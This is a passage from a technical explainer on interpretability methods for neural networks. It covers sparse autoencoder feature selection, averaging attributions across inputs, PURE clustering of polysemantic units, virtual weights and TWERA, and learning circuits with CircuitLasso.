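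Letting in features that cross the old cutoff, which is H's pre-activation of 2.9 in our example, isn't enough. This rule would let R in at 3.1 but would also keep H, leaving three active features instead of two. On the first pair in the table, with results combined across three intervention strengths, Li found an error of 0.516 for this rule and 0.033 for selecting again.

To predict which features will become active, we need to know both how close they are to the cutoff and how much they will move. On the same pair, Li used each method to pick as many features as actually became active. Choosing the features closest to the cutoff was right 43% of the time, and choosing those with the largest predicted increases was right less than 3% of the time. Ranking features by their predicted pre-activations, as the margin graph does, was right 85% of the time.

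The margin graph's advantage disappeared for large interventions. When Li removed all 16 active features at once from the lower layer of the first pair, its error was 0.670, compared with 0.631 for the ordinary graph. Using integrated gradients with five steps and then selecting again reduced the error to 0.124.

Running the model again was usually faster than using the margin graph when only the new activations were needed. On an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, exact recomputation took 2.93 milliseconds for 48 interventions at one token, and the margin graph took 10.3. The margin graph was still slower at 768 interventions, the most that Li timed. On an Apple M4 processor, the margin graph was faster at 192 or more interventions. These models are tiny, so the timings may not apply to larger ones, where each run takes longer.

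Li's results also don't show how serious the problem is for Claude's attribution graphs. Those graphs use features with a fixed threshold, which don't compete for a limited number of places, but their activations still jump at the threshold. Li's method covers this case in theory, but the experiments included only TopK and ReLU autoencoders.

Small differences between autoencoders partly determine which features appear in a graph. Li trained several autoencoders on the same layers from different random starting points, then tried to express one autoencoder's graph in terms of another's features. All the second autoencoder's features together reproduced 85% of the graph, measured by the squares of its edge weights, and its active features alone reproduced 47%. Restoring the 10% of inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%.

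### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

Li then tested whether the margin graph's predictions were also better at forecasting the model's behaviour. The test used subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. After predicting how an intervention in layer 3 would change the features in layer 4, Li wrote the predicted activations back into the model and ran the remaining layers. The error was the difference between the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb and the change that the real intervention caused:

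| Activations written into the model | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| Ordinary graph's prediction plus random new features | 0.185 |
| Original activations, with no change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

The margin graph had almost twice the error of the ordinary graph and did worse than predicting no change. But using the exact activations also did worse than predicting no change, so inaccurate feature predictions can't be the main cause of the error.

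Li traces the problem to the autoencoder's error, the part of the model's activations that it fails to reproduce. When R replaces H in our example, the autoencoder's output loses 2.9 times H's decoder vector and gains 3.1 times R's. This can be a large change even if the model's own activations have barely changed. In the real model, the error also changes and cancels most of the excess. Li's test kept the error at its original value, so nothing cancelled the excess. On the public TopK pairs, the features that entered or left the selection produced a change that was, at the median, 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own.

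An explanation of why H is active instead of R may therefore be mostly about how the autoencoder describes the model's state, and only slightly about what the model computes. Before relying on it, we should check whether the switch from R to H corresponds to a real difference in the model's activations.

The same problem affects longer chains of features. Li predicted features two layers ahead by converting the first layer's predicted changes back into model activations. The error was 0.884 for the ordinary graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. It fell to 0.053 when the estimated change was carried through the model's own activations and converted into features only at the end.

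The output test covered only one pair of autoencoders and one grammatical task. Li had also planned to test how the model copies repeated sequences, but dropped that task because Pythia-70M chose the right token on only 44% of the development prompts. The main results exclude interventions with very small effects, but when Li included them, the margin graph's error was again about twice the ordinary graph's.

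## From one input to a general account of a unit

Each contribution is specific to one input. To find out what generally makes a unit fire, we have to either combine contributions from many inputs or describe the unit in a way that doesn't depend on the input, and both approaches lose information.

### Averaging over inputs

The simplest approach is to average, but the order of the steps matters. Suppose a lower-layer feature has these values on two inputs:

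| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the feature | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient of the higher unit | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature never drives the unit, because it is active only on inputs where the unit doesn't depend on it. Multiplying the activation by the gradient on each input and then averaging correctly gives 0. Averaging the activations and gradients separately and then multiplying gives 2 × 1.5 = 3, which wrongly suggests a strong connection.

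The two results differ by the covariance of the activation and the gradient:

average(a × g) = average(a) × average(g) + covariance(a, g)

Here the covariance is −3. If the gradients had been 3 and 0, the average contribution would have been 6, but the product of the averages would still have been 3. When the target is a pre-activation one layer up, averaging before or after multiplying gives the same result, because the target's gradient is a fixed weight.

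Positive and negative contributions can cancel when averaged across inputs, as they can across positions in an image, so it helps to average them separately. The result also depends on which inputs are included. An average over all the data mostly covers inputs on which a sparse unit is inactive, while an average over the unit's strongest inputs may not apply to weaker activations.

### How often the same causes recur

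An average is most useful if roughly the same features contribute each time. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether this holds for whole tasks in five language models with up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks included addition, multiple-choice science questions and identifying who received an object. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. They called a unit shared if it appeared in at least half of these selections, then measured what fraction of a typical selection was shared.

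They also tested whether the shared units were specific to their task. They ablated them, measured the loss of accuracy, and subtracted the average loss from ablating the other tasks' shared units. A gap of zero means that a task's own units matter no more to it than another task's do. The table gives results for two scoring methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and RelP:

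| Units | Shared, EAP-IG | Shared, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Heads and whole layers recur across examples, largely because every task uses them. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but few recur. The figure of about 4% is still far above chance, since a neuron picked at random for 10% of the examples would almost never be picked for half of them.

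Sparse autoencoder features did only slightly better than neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, shared features made up 17.3% of a selection on average, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. Features and neurons were about equally specific. The set of shared features was about ten times smaller, partly because the method selected 10% of the features that changed on an example but 10% of all neurons.

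The features shared across examples can exclude those that determine the model's answer, as happened in the task of identifying who received an object. Ablating the 256 shared features left the model's accuracy at 100%. Ablating the top 10% of features chosen separately for each example lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, a reduction in its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. The researchers conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example. Averaging over examples would therefore favour the template features and weaken the ones that select the name, which are probably what we wanted to explain.

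The scoring method also affected the result. For heads and layers, the sets that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. The sets that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

These experiments explain final answers. The causes of a single hidden unit's activation might recur across inputs more often than those of a final answer, because the unit's incoming weights are fixed and it may respond to only a few things.

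### Grouping inputs by their causes

Some of the variation may come from polysemantic units, which have more than one set of causes. Suppose a unit fires on dogs and on mazes, and three lower-layer features contribute to it as follows:

| Image | Fur | Snout | Grid lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Dog 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Maze 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Maze 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.45 |

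The average suggests that the unit responds to a mixture of fur and grid lines, but none of the images contains such a mixture. If we average over the dog images and the maze images separately, we get (1.9, 1.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 2.9), and each average describes its own group of images well.

PURE, a 2024 method by Dreyer and colleagues, finds such groups automatically. It uses k-means clustering to divide the 100 images that most activate a neuron into a chosen number of groups, based on each image's list of contributions. PURE treats each group as a separate "virtual" neuron and assigns a new image to the group whose average list is closest to its own.

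Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. In ResNet-50, it separated one neuron's images into lipsticks and boars, and another's into printed letters and orcas. They measured the separation by cropping each image to the part that activated the neuron and comparing the crops using CLIP, a model that represents similar images by nearby points. The separation is better when distances are small within groups and large between them.

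By this measure, PURE separated the images better than clustering by the layer's activations, for all three networks and for two to five groups. In ResNet-101, it did nearly as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, another image model, which the researchers used as an ideal. Activations did worse partly because they reflect everything in the picture. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its images had very different activations because some also contained aeroplanes or boats. These objects had little effect on the contributions because the neuron didn't depend on them.

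One weakness is that k-means returns two groups even if a neuron has one meaning or three. When Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to split each ResNet-50 neuron's images into two groups, the groups became much more uniform for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons. PURE also sometimes put images of a single class, such as lacewings, in their own group because those images had such similar contributions.

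CLIP is also an imperfect judge. One neuron seems to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, although the neuron may be responding to the same feature in both. Dreyer and colleagues suggest testing with human judges or in controlled settings, where the correct groups are known.

PURE sorts inputs without changing the network, while later methods split the unit itself. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) takes a channel that matters for two classes and inserts an extra layer with a separate channel for each. It connects the new channels based on the average relevance of the lower-layer channels to each class, without changing the network's output. If the original channel also detected something else, both new channels detect it.

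*DUNE* (2026) is closer to PURE. It clusters normalised contributions, then divides the unit's weights among several subunits, each connected to the lower-layer units behind one concept. The subunits' activations add up exactly to the original activation. Several subunits can be active at once, which could help with a picture that contains both a dog and a maze, whereas PURE assigns the picture to only one group.

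### Virtual weights and interference

We can also try to do without inputs. In an attribution graph, an edge is the earlier feature's activation times a weight, so a natural idea is to drop the activation and read the weight alone. Part of this weight depends on the prompt, because it includes paths through attention heads. The part that passes directly through the residual stream is the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculate it for a cross-layer transcoder as

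V_st = (Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ) · e_t

where d_s,ℓ is the decoder vector that the earlier feature s writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the encoder vector of the later feature t, and the sum runs over the layers from s up to the one before t. This virtual weight describes only effects at the same token, so it can't show that a feature on "Dallas" drives another at the end of the sentence. Like an edge in the graph, it also leaves out indirect effects.

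A bigger problem is *interference*. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost any two of them have a nonzero virtual weight. Some pairs have large weights that have no effect on what the network does, because the features are never active together. In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games. Many of these weights linked it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear connection with games.

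One remedy is to weight the connections by how often the features are active together. Suppose a higher feature T has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 3 on four inputs, and two lower-layer features have these values:

| Feature | Virtual weight into T | Activations | Average contribution while T is active | Weighted by T's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0, 0, 2, 4 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Q | 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

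The virtual weights put Q first, but Q is never active together with T. The fourth column multiplies P's weight by its average activation, counting its activation as zero whenever T is silent: 0.5 × (2 + 4) / 4 = 0.75. Ameisen and colleagues prefer the measure in the last column, because weak activations often have unclear meanings. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

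TWERA = V_st × average(a_s × a_t) / average(a_t)

For P, this is 0.5 × 3.5 / 1 = 1.75. Sorting the game feature's connections by TWERA removed many unrelated features and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

TWERA filters out interference, but it also gave high scores to many connections with tiny virtual weights, because their features were often active together with the target. A high score can therefore come mostly from a correlation in the data. TWERA also handles inhibition badly, because inhibitory features are rarely active together with the features they suppress.

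### Restricting the account to addition

The other remedy is to study a narrow set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues used all 10,000 problems of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99, and kept the features that were active on at least 10 of them. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, which form about 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion pairs for a transcoder with 10 million features.

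On this domain, a plot of a feature's activation for every pair of numbers describes the feature completely. A feature that activates only when the first number ends in 6 produces stripes, and one that activates only when the sum is about 92 produces a diagonal band. After the restriction, these plots explained most of the virtual weights. Features for individual numbers fed lookup features, such as the ones for final digits 6 and 9, which in turn fed features for sums. Some lookup features also promoted answers directly. For example, the ones for 6 and 9 raised the scores of numbers ending in 5.

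These weights extend the explanation of 36 + 59 to two-digit addition in general. They suggest that the model combines several partial methods, and that almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. But this account holds only for these prompts. A lookup feature might do something else in ordinary text, where the weights that looked like interference could matter.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

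Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also start from the weights, but compare each feature with parts of the model that are easier to interpret. They multiply the feature's encoder vector by the model's token embeddings to find the tokens that should activate it. Like Arad and colleagues, they use its decoder vector to list the tokens it should promote. For example, one feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled".

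Liu and Deng call a feature *semantic* if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three tests when classified by the tokens they promote. These percentages depend on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set so that half the features in one layer they chose passed each test. A language model classified the same features without being given the labels, and its classifications mostly matched them.

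They then ablated semantic features on the prompts that activated them most. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, ablating a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than ablating a matched non-semantic feature did.

Liu and Deng also calculated how strongly each feature would attract or direct attention in the next layer, an effect that the virtual weights in *Circuit Tracing* leave out. Removing the features that stood out as directing attention changed the relevant head's attention far more than removing matched features did, with median ratios from 43 to 2,161. In the Gemma models, non-semantic features tended to have higher attention scores than semantic ones, so a feature without a clear set of tokens may still do something useful.

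In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features with a clear set of activating tokens was very high in the first layers but negligible after the first third of the network. Deeper features presumably respond to combinations that earlier layers have computed. The method doesn't measure which lower-layer features contribute to these combinations, so it shows more about what a deep unit does than about what makes it fire.

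### Learning connections from activations

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use many inputs but no gradients. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the activations of two layers and tries to predict each higher feature from a weighted sum of the lower ones. If Z_low and Z_high contain the activations on all the inputs, it looks for the table of weights A that minimises

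‖Z_high − AᵀZ_low‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer connections. The regression gives one set of connections for the whole dataset. For a single prompt, Yin and colleagues multiply the size of a feature's weight by the size of its activation. This resembles activation times gradient, but the weight comes from a regression and the product has no sign.

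They tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. The error is the average number of connections that differ from the correct circuit:

| Method | Mean error | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | About 60 seconds |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
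| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as the gradient methods and two to three times faster. Missing connections made up 81% of its errors. The test used the models' own components, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is for learned features, whose true connections nobody knows.

A regression can't reliably distinguish a cause from a correlation. If two lower-layer features always have the same activation and only one feeds the higher unit, both predict the unit equally well, and the penalty doesn't favor the right one. But the gradient is zero for the feature that isn't connected.

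Yin and colleagues found a likely example when they applied the method to sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small, using 8,551 sentences from a grammar dataset. They traced a layer 12 feature for words ending in "-self" back to related features in layer 8, which is plausible. But the method also connected the layer 12 feature to a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11. The researchers consider this connection spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occurred in the same sentences. They warn against treating the weights as exact causal effects.

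Activation times gradient could help check whether the hunger feature drives the "-self" feature. We would take sentences in which both features are active, run a backward pass from the "-self" feature and look at the hunger feature's contribution. If the contribution is close to zero in every sentence, and ablating the hunger feature doesn't change the "-self" feature either, the two are probably active together because of what the sentences contain, not because one drives the other.
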